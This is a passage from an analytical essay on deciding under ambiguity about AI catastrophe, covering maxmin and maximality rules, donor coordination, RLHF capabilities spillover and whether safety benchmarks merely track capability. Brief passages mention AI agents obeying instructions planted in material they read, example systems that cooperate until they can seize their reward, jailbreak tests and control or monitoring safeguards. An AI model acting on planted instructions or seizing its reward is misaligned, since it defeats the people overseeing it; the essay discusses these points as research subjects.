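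The same thing happens in medicine. The maxmin doctor treated the patient who might be ill, but a doctor who applied maxmin to the difference their own actions made would refuse, because treatment lowered expected utility by 3.5 in one study and raised it by 2.5 in the other. Neither doctor would treat the patient who was certainly ill. It is hard to see why a patient should want a doctor to reason this way.

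### How careful donors can do worse together

Greaves and colleagues argue that a purely benevolent person would not be averse to ambiguity in their own contribution. In their main example, Bussaba and Rochana each choose between the two urns. Someone will draw one ball from each urn. Bussaba wins if the ball from her chosen urn is black, and Rochana wins if the ball from hers is red. A winning bet on the known urn saves 10 lives, and a winning bet on the unknown urn does slightly more good, equivalent to saving 10 + x lives.

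Suppose x is 0.5 and the probability of each colour in the unknown urn is between 40 and 60 per cent. The known urn is worth 5 lives to each woman and the unknown urn between 4.2 and 6.3, so each chooses the known urn if her α is above about 0.62. Exactly one of them then wins, which saves 10 lives for certain. If both had chosen the unknown urn, exactly one would still have won, saving 10.5 lives for certain. Under maxmin they would give up as many as 2.5 extra lives this way.

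Groups of benevolent people can also do badly because they have false beliefs or can't communicate. To exclude such cases, Greaves and colleagues define strong collective defeat as a situation where everyone agrees on the probabilities, and every stable combination of choices (one that no one would want to depart from alone) is certain to turn out no better than some other combination, and might turn out worse. Bussaba and Rochana's case qualifies. Even if Bussaba rang Rochana and promised to use the unknown urn, Rochana would still see a contribution worth between 4.2 and 6.3, and would still choose the known urn.

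If they cared about the total instead, they could get stuck on the known urn too, because one person switching alone would make the total ambiguous. But they could solve this with a phone call, because once either of them committed to the unknown urn, the other would want to join her.

AI funders could undermine each other in the same way. Suppose exactly one of two approaches to alignment will work, and it will save 3 units if someone funds it. Each of two funders can back one approach or pay for audits that are sure to save 1 unit. If both apply maxmin to their own contributions, both choose audits and save 2 units in total, although backing different approaches would have saved 3 for certain.

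I find this convincing for cases where one remedy succeeds exactly when the other fails, but I am less sure how often AI policy is like that. If both approaches to alignment could fail together, the funders who chose audits might have saved 2 units when the alternative would have saved none, so their choice would not be a sure mistake.

Greaves and colleagues have a stronger case against a related attitude, aversion to risk in one's own contribution. A person with that attitude may reject an option that is at least as likely as the alternative to reach every level of overall good, and more likely to reach some. Ambiguity aversion about one's contribution need not lead to this mistake, so the main objection to it is collective defeat. Greaves and colleagues conclude only that these preferences are not purely benevolent. They do not claim that the collective argument is decisive, or that it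 shows the preferences to be immoral.

### What counts as doing nothing

A donor has to measure a contribution against a baseline, and the choice of baseline can matter a great deal. Suppose someone has a bet on red from the unknown urn and can exchange it for a bet on black from the same urn, plus a bonus worth 19. Each bet is worth between 40 and 60. If the urn is 60 per cent red, the exchange loses 20 on the bet and gains only 19 from the bonus. A maxmin bettor who judges the exchange by the difference it makes will therefore keep red. If they had started with black and been offered the reverse exchange with the same bonus, they would have kept black.

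*Better difference-making views*, an essay mainly about aversion to risk, similarly objects that such views favor whatever counts as the default and may lead to general inaction, since almost any action could backfire. For example, a government that saw continued AI development as the default would want to be sure that a pause was safe before imposing one, but if a pause were already in force, it would want the same assurance before lifting it.

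To get round this, the essay considers minimax regret, which compares each option with the best one available instead of with doing nothing. When e is known to be 2 per cent, alignment work can fall short of audits by at most 0.98 units, and audits can fall short of alignment work by at most 1, so minimax regret narrowly favours alignment work.

### Reasons to care about one's own contribution

Greaves and colleagues suspect that many donors really want a more meaningful life. Someone who buys bednets can expect to have saved children, whereas someone who works against extinction will probably never make the difference between survival and disaster. They understand this motive but doubt that it makes sense for people who find meaning in benevolence, because those people would be acting less benevolently in order to feel that they had been benevolent.

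Accountability seems a better defence. A government agency or charity spends other people's money, and those people can reasonably ask what it achieved. It can't answer by pointing out how dangerous the world is. If it may fund anything that might help in the worst case, people also can't easily tell when it has wasted its budget.

This is a good reason for an agency to worry about e, but I doubt it is a good reason to worry about p. An agency that could show its work removed 2 per cent of the hazard would have little to apologise for if the hazard turned out to be low, just as nobody accuses a fire brigade of waste after a year with few fires.

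Another possible defence is that donors know more about their own effects than about the state of the world. This is often true of bednets but much less true of preventing an AI catastrophe, because the donor's contribution is proportional to pe and so depends on both unknown numbers.

Buchak leaves open whether charitable giving is an individual or a collective enterprise. On the individual view, a donor treats everyone else's donations as fixed. On the collective view, donors ask what their giving achieves together. Greaves and colleagues accept that members of a group who are averse to risk in their joint contribution can't defeat one another's aims, but they wonder why the group should include only some donors. If it includes everyone, little may be left of the idea of making a difference oneself.

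Laura Duffy modelled both attitudes in Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*. She compared two projects for reducing existential threats. The risky one might do a lot of good but might also increase the danger, while the conservative one would probably help a little. She modelled each with effects lasting 100 to 1,000 years and with effects lasting 10,000 to 100,000 years. In the table, a score of 3 means at least 1,000 units of benefit per $1,000, and a negative score means the project is worse than doing nothing. Scores are best compared within a column. The last column also includes moderate risk aversion.

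| Project | No aversion | Own contribution, mild ambiguity aversion | Own contribution, strong ambiguity aversion | State of the world, strong ambiguity aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky, longer effects | 5 | 3 | −5 | −4 |
| Conservative, longer effects | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Risky, shorter effects | 3 | 1 | −3 | −2 |
| Conservative, shorter effects | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

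Strong ambiguity aversion makes the risky projects worse than doing nothing in both of the last two columns, but the conservative ones remain at least as good as bednets. In these results, the possibility of doing harm matters much more than whether the donor cares about the world or about their own contribution. Similarly, in the alignment example, the two measures agreed under maxmin once e could be negative.

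Many of Duffy's inputs are guesses, and she distinguishes only eight bad states of the world, based on whether hens or shrimp are suffering greatly and whether a catastrophe destroys the value of the future. So her model is a rather crude test of how much ambiguity a project adds to the world or removes from it.

In these models, a project gets credit for lowering the probability of a catastrophe. Some donors would apply a much stricter standard and give credit only if their money actually prevented one. Duffy considers a donor who would choose a gamble to save 1,000 people over saving 10 for certain only if the gamble had at least a 3 per cent chance of success. Her model suggests that, by the stricter standard, this donor would not fund any of the four existential projects, including the conservative ones.

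## When the remedy might do harm

Maxmin and minimax regret always recommend something, even when e might be negative. Some philosophers think a decision rule should sometimes make no recommendation. On their view, if nobody can tell whether a remedy would lower or raise the hazard, the remedy is neither better than doing nothing, nor worse, nor equally good.

### Why there may be no ranking

The argument has four premises:

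1. Someone who wants to do good impartially should judge an option by all its consequences, including indirect ones in the distant future.
2. The evidence about those consequences is too thin to support a single probability distribution, so a reasonable person will have a set of them.
3. One option is better than another only if it has the higher expected value on every distribution in the set. This is the maximality rule.
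4. For work against AI catastrophe, the set includes distributions on which the work does more harm than good, and others on which it does more good than harm.

If all four are true, an impartial altruist has no reason of this kind to prefer such work to doing nothing, or to prefer doing nothing to such work. Mogensen (2019) made an argument of this form about charities in *Maximal cluelessness*, and DiGiovanni (2025) applied one to AI safety in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*.

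The third premise does not exclude every remedy that could backfire. The expected effect under each distribution includes both the possible harm and the possible benefit, so the ranking fails only if expected harm exceeds expected benefit under at least one distribution. *A note against the maximality rule*, a critical essay, describes someone who puts the probability that an AI pause lowers the risk anywhere from 0.45 to 0.65. Suppose a pause removes 10 per cent of the hazard if it works and adds 10 per cent if it backfires. The expected e is then −1 per cent at a probability of 0.45 and 3 per cent at 0.65, so maximality cannot rank the pause against doing nothing.

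Having no ranking is different from a tie. Suppose the pause also brought a small, certain benefit worth as much as removing 0.5 per cent of the hazard. If the two options had been equally good, this would make the pause better. Here it only moves the range to between −0.5 and 3.5 per cent, which still includes zero, so there is still no ranking.

Under maximality, a person may choose any option that no alternative beats on every distribution. In the earlier example, audits were sure to save 1 unit, while alignment work might save 4 units or lose 1. Audits beat doing nothing on every distribution, so maximality rules out doing nothing. But audits do not beat alignment work on every distribution, so the funder may choose alignment work, even though it does not beat doing nothing on every distribution either. DiGiovanni points out the oddity that an intervention that is sure to help need not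 be preferable to one that might do harm.

Mogensen finds maximality attractive because it yields no preference where the evidence supports none, whereas under maxmin people must act as if the worst estimate were correct. He claims only that nobody can yet rule maximality out.

The rule has an awkward consequence when choices come one after another. Mogensen describes a case from the philosopher Adam Elga involving two bets. The first pays $15 if a proposition is false and loses $10 if it is true, and the second does the reverse. Anyone who takes both gains $5 for certain. But if the probability of the proposition could be anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent, neither bet is better than declining it, so maximality allows a person to turn down both. A funder who assesses grants one at a time could reject two research projects that would certainly help if both were funded, because each backfires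 in exactly the cases where the other succeeds.

### Consequences nobody has thought of

Mogensen's main example compares two charities unrelated to AI. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 to grant a sick child's wish, while the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets, could save a young child's life for about $4,500 by a 2018 estimate. Judged by direct effects alone, the second looks far better. But saving children may also raise the population or, if parents then choose to have fewer children, lower it, and studies disagree about which. A larger population might strain the environment or produce more inventions. Any of these changes might slightly alter the chance of human extinction, and with enough future lives at stake, even a tiny change in that chance could outweigh the children saved. Mogensen concludes that an impartial donor who follows maximality need not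 prefer bednets to wishes.

Mogensen doubts that working directly on extinction avoids this problem, because there is no good evidence that efforts such as raising awareness of the dangers of AI achieve their ultimate aims, and he expects none soon. He is therefore sceptical that maximality would require anyone to support such efforts, though it would not forbid them.

DiGiovanni's argument relies on unawareness, which means that people have not thought of many of the possibilities that matter, or have thought of them only in outline. For example, the category "misaligned AI takes over" includes both a future in which AI destroys everything people value and one in which it leaves them a share of the universe. Anyone valuing the whole category must guess how much weight to give each possibility in it. Possibilities nobody has thought of go into a residual category, which is even harder to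 value.

To show what this does to a real intervention, DiGiovanni models work on AI control, meaning techniques for keeping AI systems in check even if their goals are bad. The work shifts probability between four long-run futures, in which power lies with rogue AI, benevolent humans, malevolent humans or something else. The value of the work is the sum of these shifts, each multiplied by the value of the future concerned. Changing a few assumptions within DiGiovanni's ranges reverses the sign:

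| Assumption that changes | Favourable version | Unfavourable version |
|---|---|---|
| How good a future under benevolent humans would be | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |
| Whether the work makes rogue AI less or more likely | +0.0005 | −0.0045 |
| Whether preventing rogue AI mostly leads to benevolent human rule or to something else | +0.0010 | −0.0003 |

DiGiovanni acknowledges that the numbers are invented. The sign can flip if the ranges are this wide, so the argument depends on whether anyone can defend narrower ones. DiGiovanni thinks nobody can, partly because people do not discover possibilities at random. Those who like to act may notice mostly the considerations that favour acting, and nobody knows how far, or even in which direction, to correct for such biases. A related essay, *Should you go with your best guess?*, describes a person in this position as suspending judgement and having no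 best guess at all, which it distinguishes from merely distrusting exact numbers or expecting to change one's mind.

If e measures protection against rogue AI, only the middle row of the table is about its sign. The top row is about whether it would be good for humans to keep control, which matters to someone who values the universe impartially. A government that only wants its citizens to survive can take that for granted. It still has to worry that the work will fail or cause some other disaster, but its uncertainty is much narrower than what DiGiovanni describes.

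### Is success likelier than harm?

Greaves and MacAskill offer two replies in their defence of strong longtermism. They accept that nobody can foresee all the effects of funding AI safety, but think it would be overly pessimistic to insist that success is no more likely than making things worse. They also think that no reasonable set of probabilities includes one on which spending to reduce AI risk saves only 0.001 lives per $100. They are more confident that this figure would be unreasonable as a single, precise estimate.

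A figure that low would require several gloomy assumptions at once. If there will be only 100 trillion future people, the hazard is 0.001 per cent, and $1 billion removes only 0.001 per cent of the hazard, then the expected benefit is 10,000 lives per $1 billion, or 0.001 lives per $100. Bednets, at $4,500 a life, save about 0.02 lives per $100.

These assumptions make the benefit small but keep it positive. DiGiovanni replies that Greaves and MacAskill greatly understate the potential for backfire. The objection matters under maximality, where the verdict depends on the sign of the effect. If the set includes an expected e of −0.001 per cent, the same calculation gives 0.001 lives lost per $100, and a larger future population increases the loss.

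Their point that success is likelier than harm does concern the sign of e, and it is plausible for research by people who are trying to make AI safer. But the sign of the expected e also depends on the sizes of the benefit and the harm. If research has a 60 per cent chance of removing 1 per cent of the hazard and a 40 per cent chance of adding 2 per cent, success is likelier than harm, but the expected e is −0.2 per cent. To exclude a negative e, one needs evidence about how a particular measure might backfire and how badly, and this will differ between alignment research and a pause.

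### Objections to maximality

Maximality is very sensitive to the edges of the set. If the lowest probability that a pause would help were 0.51 instead of 0.45, the pause in the example would be better than doing nothing on every distribution. Vinding (2026) objects in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* that there is no sharp boundary between plausible and implausible distributions, so an arbitrary choice of where to draw the line can determine the verdict. Maxmin has the same defect, since it also depends on the extremes.

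Vinding would replace the yes-or-no ranking with one that has degrees. One suggested formula divides the difference between the midpoints of two options' ranges by the sum of their half-widths. If the hazard is known, a pause with an e between −1 and 3 per cent scores 0.5 against doing nothing. But uncertainty shared by both options also changes the score. If the hazard could be anywhere from 0.1 to 10 per cent, the score drops close to zero, although nobody has learned anything new about the pause.

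In *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions*, Thornley (2026) accepts maximality and tries to draw more advice from it. Suppose someone can choose between 40 for certain, 100 if some proposition is true, and 100 if it is false, and the proposition's probability is between 30 and 70 per cent. Each gamble might be worth only 30, so neither beats the certain 40 on every probability distribution. Tossing a coin to choose between the gambles is worth 50 whatever the probability, so it beats the 40 on every distribution. Thornley therefore recommends choosing an option that is uniquely best on at least one distribution. In the discussion below the essay, Thornley conceded that a proposed shortcut for ruling out the other options does not work.

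Both essays won prizes in a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. According to Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, the competition drew 76 entries, none of which significantly changed the minds of the three judges, who included Mogensen and DiGiovanni. One judge doubted that Thornley's rule offers much support for any choice. For example, staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be uniquely best on one probability distribution and terrible on another that favours leaving to campaign for a pause.

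Another prize-winning essay defended a form of "bracketing", basing decisions on the consequences one is not clueless about. This seems to favour bias audits, because their likely beneficiaries are job applicants alive today. But audits also have long-run effects, which may be good for some future people and bad for others. For this reason, the judges were pessimistic that bracketing could guide action.

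### Precautions against precautions

Under the strong form of the precautionary principle, governments should act against a possible serious harm before anyone has proved that it will happen. Cass Sunstein objects that precautions carry unproven risks too, so a government that applied the principle consistently could neither act nor refrain from acting. For AI, it would have to forbid further development, which might end in catastrophe, and also forbid a pause, which might delay medical treatments or leave the field to less careful developers. He thinks the principle seems helpful only because people notice some of the risks and overlook the others.

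Stephen Gardiner's narrower principle avoids the contradiction. It calls for worst-case reasoning only when the threat is realistic and Rawls's conditions hold. Those conditions require that the precaution secure an acceptable outcome. A pause that could itself raise the hazard does not meet that requirement, so the principle does not apply to it.

Someone also has to decide which threats are realistic, both from AI and from the remedies. Carpenter and colleagues propose that insurance underwriters assess detailed catastrophe scenarios, which could help. Their model is a US terrorism insurance programme that in 2024 asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. Carpenter and colleagues expect the exercise to temper both excessive pessimism and complacency, because a scenario has to be specific before anyone can price it.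 Underwriters could also price scenarios in which a pause goes wrong, though their estimates would still be judgements about events that have never happened.

### Continued development as the default

Maximality often leaves several options open, so people need another way to choose among them. The economist Truman Bewley suggested that they keep to the status quo unless an alternative is better on every distribution. Their choice then depends on what counts as the status quo, as it did for donors who judged by their own contribution. If e is between −1 and 3 per cent, a government following this rule would stay with continued development or a pause, whichever it started from.

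For AI, the phrase "doing nothing" is misleading. Unlike a donor who does nothing and keeps the money, a government that does nothing allows companies to go on building more capable systems, which could change the world more than most policies would. The hazard p is the risk of catastrophe if that development continues. Maximality gives continued development no priority over a pause, and it permits both when they cannot be ranked. DiGiovanni likewise denies privileging inaction, and asks only whether there is more reason to intervene than not to.

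The baseline also includes what other people will do. Suppose a campaigner persuades a funder to switch from alignment work, which might do 4 units of good or 1 unit of harm, to audits, which are sure to do 1 unit of good. Audits are better than doing nothing, but the switch might do 2 units more good than continuing the alignment work, or 3 units less. As DiGiovanni notes, an intervention can lose its guarantee of doing good by displacing another that might have done more.

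### When preventing extinction makes things worse

So far, backfire has meant that e is negative. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, describes a case in which the remedy works as intended but may still do harm. Humanity could survive for a billion years in great happiness, or equally long in misery, for instance if a small oligarchy enslaved almost everyone.

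His model has four futures. The unit of value is a year of life at an extraordinary level of happiness. The last column gives the weights for a moderately risk-averse person, who would rather have 72 for certain than an 80 per cent chance of 100.

| Future | Value | Probability | Risk-averse weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 0.001% | 0.000003% |
| Mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | about 99% | about 98.5% |
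| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | about 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 0.00001% | 0.000015% |

A donation lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, so e is 0.1 per cent, and the other futures become more likely in proportion. Expected value rises by about a billion units, because the happy future is a hundred times as probable as the miserable one. The risk-averse person gives the miserable future nearly five times the weight of the happy one, so for them the donation is worse than doing nothing. They should even prefer a charity that works for a painless end to humanity. Pettigrew expects many readers to treat this conclusion as a refutation of the moral assumptions behind longtermism, but he takes no side himself.

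Buchak's risk-avoidant donors favoured insurance against catastrophe because catastrophe was the worst possible outcome. In Pettigrew's model, extinction is bad but a miserable future is far worse. His argument is about risk aversion when every probability is known, but ambiguity can cause a similar problem without risk aversion. If the miserable future might be more likely than the happy one, preventing extinction lowers expected value under some probabilities in the range and raises it under others, so maximality does not rank it above or below the alternative.

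The argument is weaker against measures that improve the future as well as prolong it. If both charities in Pettigrew's example spend some of their money on making the better futures more likely, preventing extinction soon becomes the better choice for the person in the table, though not for someone slightly more risk-averse. Alignment research aims for this kind of improvement, because it is meant to affect what AI systems do with their power. But it would not help if the systems were aligned with an oligarchy.

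### Is ambiguity aversion rational?

Greaves and MacAskill regard ambiguity aversion as irrational and cite a critical survey by Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein (2009). One of the survey's main objections is that ambiguity-averse people may change their plans in ways they could have foreseen, and may therefore refuse free information.

Ellsberg's urn with 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones illustrates this. A maxmin bettor prefers "black or yellow", whose lowest expected utility is 66.7, to "red or yellow", whose lowest is 33.3. Suppose someone offers to tell the bettor whether the ball is yellow before they choose. If it is yellow, both bets win, but if it is not, red has a probability of at least one third while black might have none, so the bettor switches to "red or yellow". Accepting the offer therefore leaves them with the bet they liked less, and beforehand they would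 give up as much as 33.3 units of utility to avoid hearing the answer.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein think the choices people make in Ellsberg's experiments probably come from habits that make sense in ordinary life, where a person who offers a bet on an unknown urn may well know what is in it. This explanation seems less convincing for the people who kept to their choices after Ellsberg explained the conflict to them.

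H. Orri Stefánsson and Richard Bradley (2019) defend a different view, in which people can care about chances as well as outcomes. Someone might think that raising a patient's chance of survival from 40 to 50 per cent matters more than raising it from 50 to 60. That person would prefer a treatment with a known 50 per cent success rate to one whose rate is equally likely to be 40 or 60 per cent, and their beliefs would be consistent. Thomas Rowe and Alex Voorhoeve (2018) also treat caution about unknown probabilities as permissible, and work out what it implies for distributing benefits fairly. Their examples include new medical treatments and climate policy.

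Even if ambiguity aversion is rational, public bodies may have no right to act on it, as Fleurbaey argued about regulators. *Decision Thresholds for Medical Tests Under Ambiguity Aversion* argues that doctors should also ignore it when public health insurance pays, because the caution then costs other people money.

Pettigrew gives an opposing reason, again about risk. The leader of eight roped climbers must decide, without consulting them, whether to attempt a dangerous stretch where one fall would injure everyone. She knows that five would go on and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, because a decision that might harm people should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. A government could extend this reasoning to citizens who dislike unknown probabilities, and it would then be respecting their attitude rather than indulging its own. But the climbers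 know that turning back is safe, whereas cautious citizens don't know how safe either a pause or continued development would be.

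## Alignment research: uncertain benefit and capabilities spillover

The values of e used so far for alignment research, 2 per cent or a range such as −1 to 4 per cent, are only illustrative. Nobody has measured the true figure. Researchers can test whether a method changes how today's AI models behave, but a catastrophe would probably involve systems that do not exist yet.

Some evidence suggests that safety work achieves things ordinary progress does not. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reviews research on AI agents, which carry out tasks using software tools. It concludes that training aimed at safety made agents much less vulnerable than gains in general capability would predict. One such vulnerability is obeying malicious instructions planted in material the agent reads. But halving this problem would not halve the hazard if a catastrophe is more likely to come from some other failure.

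The direct benefit is also only part of e. Suppose research removes a proportion b of the hazard but has side effects that raise it by a proportion g, for example by speeding up AI development. The remaining risk is p(1 − b)(1 + g), so

e = 1 − (1 − b)(1 + g).

If g is 1 per cent, e is about 3 per cent when b is 4 per cent and −1 per cent when b is zero. Research backfires when g is greater than b/(1 − b), which is roughly b for small values.

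Capabilities spillover occurs when safety research also makes AI systems more capable or speeds their development. It could raise g by making AI more profitable or by giving capability researchers useful ideas. Safety research could also raise g without spillover, by reassuring people enough that they use AI more widely.

### More useful models, more investment

The standard example of capabilities spillover is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and the developer trains the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. Alignment researchers worked on RLHF as a first step towards supervising more capable systems. OpenAI then used it to train ChatGPT, which by one estimate had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after its launch.

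Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI, defends that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). A critic in the comments makes a strong case against it, arguing that RLHF was almost the only important difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3, and that ChatGPT set off a race between Google and Microsoft. The critic estimates that this added about $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities. The critic also doesn't think other companies were about to do the same thing, because the only other lab with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded.

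Christiano replies that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and because the public had not noticed how much language models had improved. He thinks training a model to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect. He also thinks holding RLHF back would have let people underestimate AI for longer, making progress slower at first and more abrupt later.

The two disagreed less once they discussed numbers. The critic guessed that total AI investment in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano accepted that as plausible and guessed that the increase would bring very advanced AI forward by one or two weeks. He estimated that the ChatGPT release as a whole would bring it forward by one to four weeks. The critic thought that each dollar of this money would speed up AI three to five times as much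 as an average dollar of AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards building very advanced systems.

To convert weeks into g, we need to know how much an earlier arrival of advanced AI raises the hazard. Suppose that arriving a year earlier raises it by a tenth, and that RLHF caused all of the speed-up.

| Estimate | How much sooner | g |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion of extra investment | 1–2 weeks | 0.2–0.4% |
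| The whole ChatGPT release | 1–4 weeks | 0.2–0.8% |
| $10 billion, with the critic's multiplier | 3–10 weeks | 0.6–1.9% |

On these figures, RLHF would have been worthwhile if it directly removed 2 per cent of the hazard, and harmful if it removed nothing. In the earlier choice between alignment work and audits, minimax regret favoured alignment work unless e might be below −2 per cent. A minimax regret funder would therefore have supported RLHF even on the critic's numbers, while a maxmin funder who thought b might be zero would have rejected it on Christiano's numbers. If arriving a year earlier raised the hazard by half instead of a tenth, every g in the table would be five times as large, and the critic's upper figure would change the minimax regret choice too.

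Another objection to Christiano is that his work made no difference if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, and sped up AI if they would not have. He answers that doing something sooner, or differently, still matters. That seems right, but it applies to the harm as well as the benefit. The sooner others would have developed a method, the closer both b and g are to zero, so the inevitability of RLHF is a reason to expect a small e, whether positive or negative.

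Better evidence could settle part of this dispute. OpenAI released one version of GPT-3.5 trained on demonstrations and highly rated answers, and a later one trained with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. But the two versions may also have had different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF. The critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which apparently didn't use RLHF at first and behaved so badly that the critic called it "economically unviable". The claim that it didn't use RLHF relied on another commenter's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

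A fair test would train the same model both ways and offer both versions to customers through the same interface. This would measure how much RLHF adds to a product's value, but not how much the resulting investment adds to the hazard, which is the harder part of g to estimate.

### Ideas that speed up capability research

Safety researchers study how AI systems learn, plan and fail, and people who want to build stronger systems can use the same knowledge. Christiano favours creating small examples of dangerous behaviour, such as a system that cooperates until it has a chance to seize its reward. One commenter objects that the examples most like a future dangerous system would share some of the sources of its abilities, so building them would advance capabilities.

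Even measuring danger can produce information that helps advance capabilities. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, internal data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This may have protected Anthropic's business as much as the public. A developer can limit spillover by keeping results secret, but outsiders then cannot check the results or use them to make their own systems safer.

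Christiano's general reply is that safety researchers are a small part of the field and are not trying to speed it up, so they probably cause only a small part of its progress. A commenter doubted this, arguing that capabilities are much easier to advance than alignment. Christiano answered that capabilities researchers would benefit from this ease too, so safety researchers' share of the progress need not be larger. He also noted that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, came from Google researchers who were not working on alignment.

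This is a reasonable argument about the average project, but a few projects could account for most of the spillover, as the critics of RLHF believe. Christiano accepts that the details of a particular case could overturn his general expectation. A funder choosing between projects therefore needs to consider what capability researchers could learn from each one, as well as the size of the field.

Developers could trace which of their training methods came from safety teams and test how much slower progress would be without them, but they do not seem to keep the necessary records. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites Anthropic's estimate that about 6 per cent of its research computing went to safety, which relied on best-effort labels for a single week. A company with only a rough idea of how much safety research it does is unlikely to know how much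 of that research spills over into capabilities.

### Reassurance and wider use

RLHF rewards answers that look good to the people rating them, including some that are not good. A developer might therefore remove the visible problems, conclude that the model is safe and give it more responsibility. Suppose that research makes each use of a model 20 per cent less dangerous, and that the developer responds by allowing 30 per cent more use. If the hazard is proportional to use, the remaining risk is 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04 times what it was, so e is −4 per cent even though the research worked as intended.

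Christiano doubts that leaving visible problems alone would make developers look for deeper solutions. He expects they would use another superficial fix or adopt RLHF later. He also thinks RLHF helps researchers create realistic examples of models misleading the people who supervise them. These arguments answer the claim that RLHF displaces better solutions, but they leave open whether apparent success leads to wider use.

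Alignment research may lead developers to release models sooner. According to Gan, Anthropic told investors in its registration statement that it has delayed releases and limited access to models so that safety measures could keep pace with capabilities. If a release is waiting on safety measures, research that supplies them brings it forward. The research is not necessarily harmful, because a later release without those measures might have been worse. To find out, one would need to know how much developers expand access after good safety results, and whether those results predict how the models behave afterwards.

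### What safety scores measure

Whether safety results deserve this trust depends partly on what the tests measure. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines whether common safety benchmarks, the standard tests used to score models, measure anything besides general capability. The paper uses "safetywashing" to mean presenting ordinary capability gains as safety progress.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then calculated the single dimension along which the models differed most, which accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation, and used each model's position on it as a capability score. Next, they calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety score, with safety scores arranged so that higher always meant safer. A correlation of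 1 means the two scores rank the models in the same order, and −1 means the opposite order.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving helpful answers in conversation | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
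| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get round restrictions | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined are closely tied to capability. A developer could improve these scores just by training a larger model, so an improvement is poor evidence that safety research achieved anything. A reduction in sycophancy would be better evidence, because sycophancy gets worse as models become more capable.

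A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70 per cent of the time when it is 70 per cent confident. The choice of measure can greatly affect how strongly calibration scores correlate with accuracy. Among the chat models, the Brier score, a common measure, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, because it rewards correct answers as well as appropriate confidence. A measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 0.20.

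The correlations do not show what caused the safety scores to rise. Companies with more capable models may also do more safety training, in which case the two scores would rise together even if the training caused the safety gains. Safety training cannot fully explain the correlations, since Ren and colleagues also found fairly high ones (0.70 for TruthfulQA) among base models, which have not yet had the extra training that turns them into chatbots. But they go too far when they conclude that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide to research. Much of that theory is about how future systems might fail, which a comparison of chatbots from 2024 cannot test.

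A high correlation also does not show that safety research made models more capable, though it could lead to such a spillover. If a company rewards its safety team for raising a score that depends on capability, the team may end up doing capability research. Ren and colleagues think this has happened with "scalable oversight", which began as research into supervising AI systems that people cannot fully check. They say people increasingly use the term for methods that improve performance in mathematics.

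Later studies suggest that tests of behaviour depend less on capability than tests of knowledge do. *PropensityBench* (2025) measures how readily models act dangerously when given the tools to do so, such as in cybersecurity. It found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular ranking of general ability. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) ran four safety tests for agents on up to 22 models. After adjusting for general knowledge, it detected no relationship between scores on the three tests with the broadest coverage and success at ordinary agent tasks.

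The same study also found that, on one test, a program that called everything unsafe would have beaten five of the 21 models with valid results. The three tests with the broadest coverage ranked the same models differently. Among the first seven models, those that did well on one test tended to do badly on another, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02, so researchers who stopped at seven might have reported a trade-off between two kinds of safety that did not exist.

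Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, found similar disagreement on a larger scale. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of which concerned safety, and grouped the benchmarks by what they were supposed to measure. Safety benchmarks in the same group often ranked the models quite differently, and in some cases benchmarks with a similar format agreed better than benchmarks on the same subject. One accuracy score that was supposed to measure bias agreed more closely with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias, yet it was often the only bias score that companies reported for their recent models. Ren and colleagues had warned two years earlier about developers using a score of this kind as evidence of safety.

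Scores on the newer behavioural tests are less likely to reflect capability rather than safety, but the tests don't all measure the same property, so it is risky to infer e from any one of them. A method that improves one score by 30 per cent may not improve another, and nobody knows which score, if any, best predicts a catastrophe.

### Low risk without proof of a remedy

A developer's assessment of its own models is another possible source of evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, based on claims about capability, alignment and safeguards. For example, it claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards such as monitoring would catch or limit any harmful behaviour.

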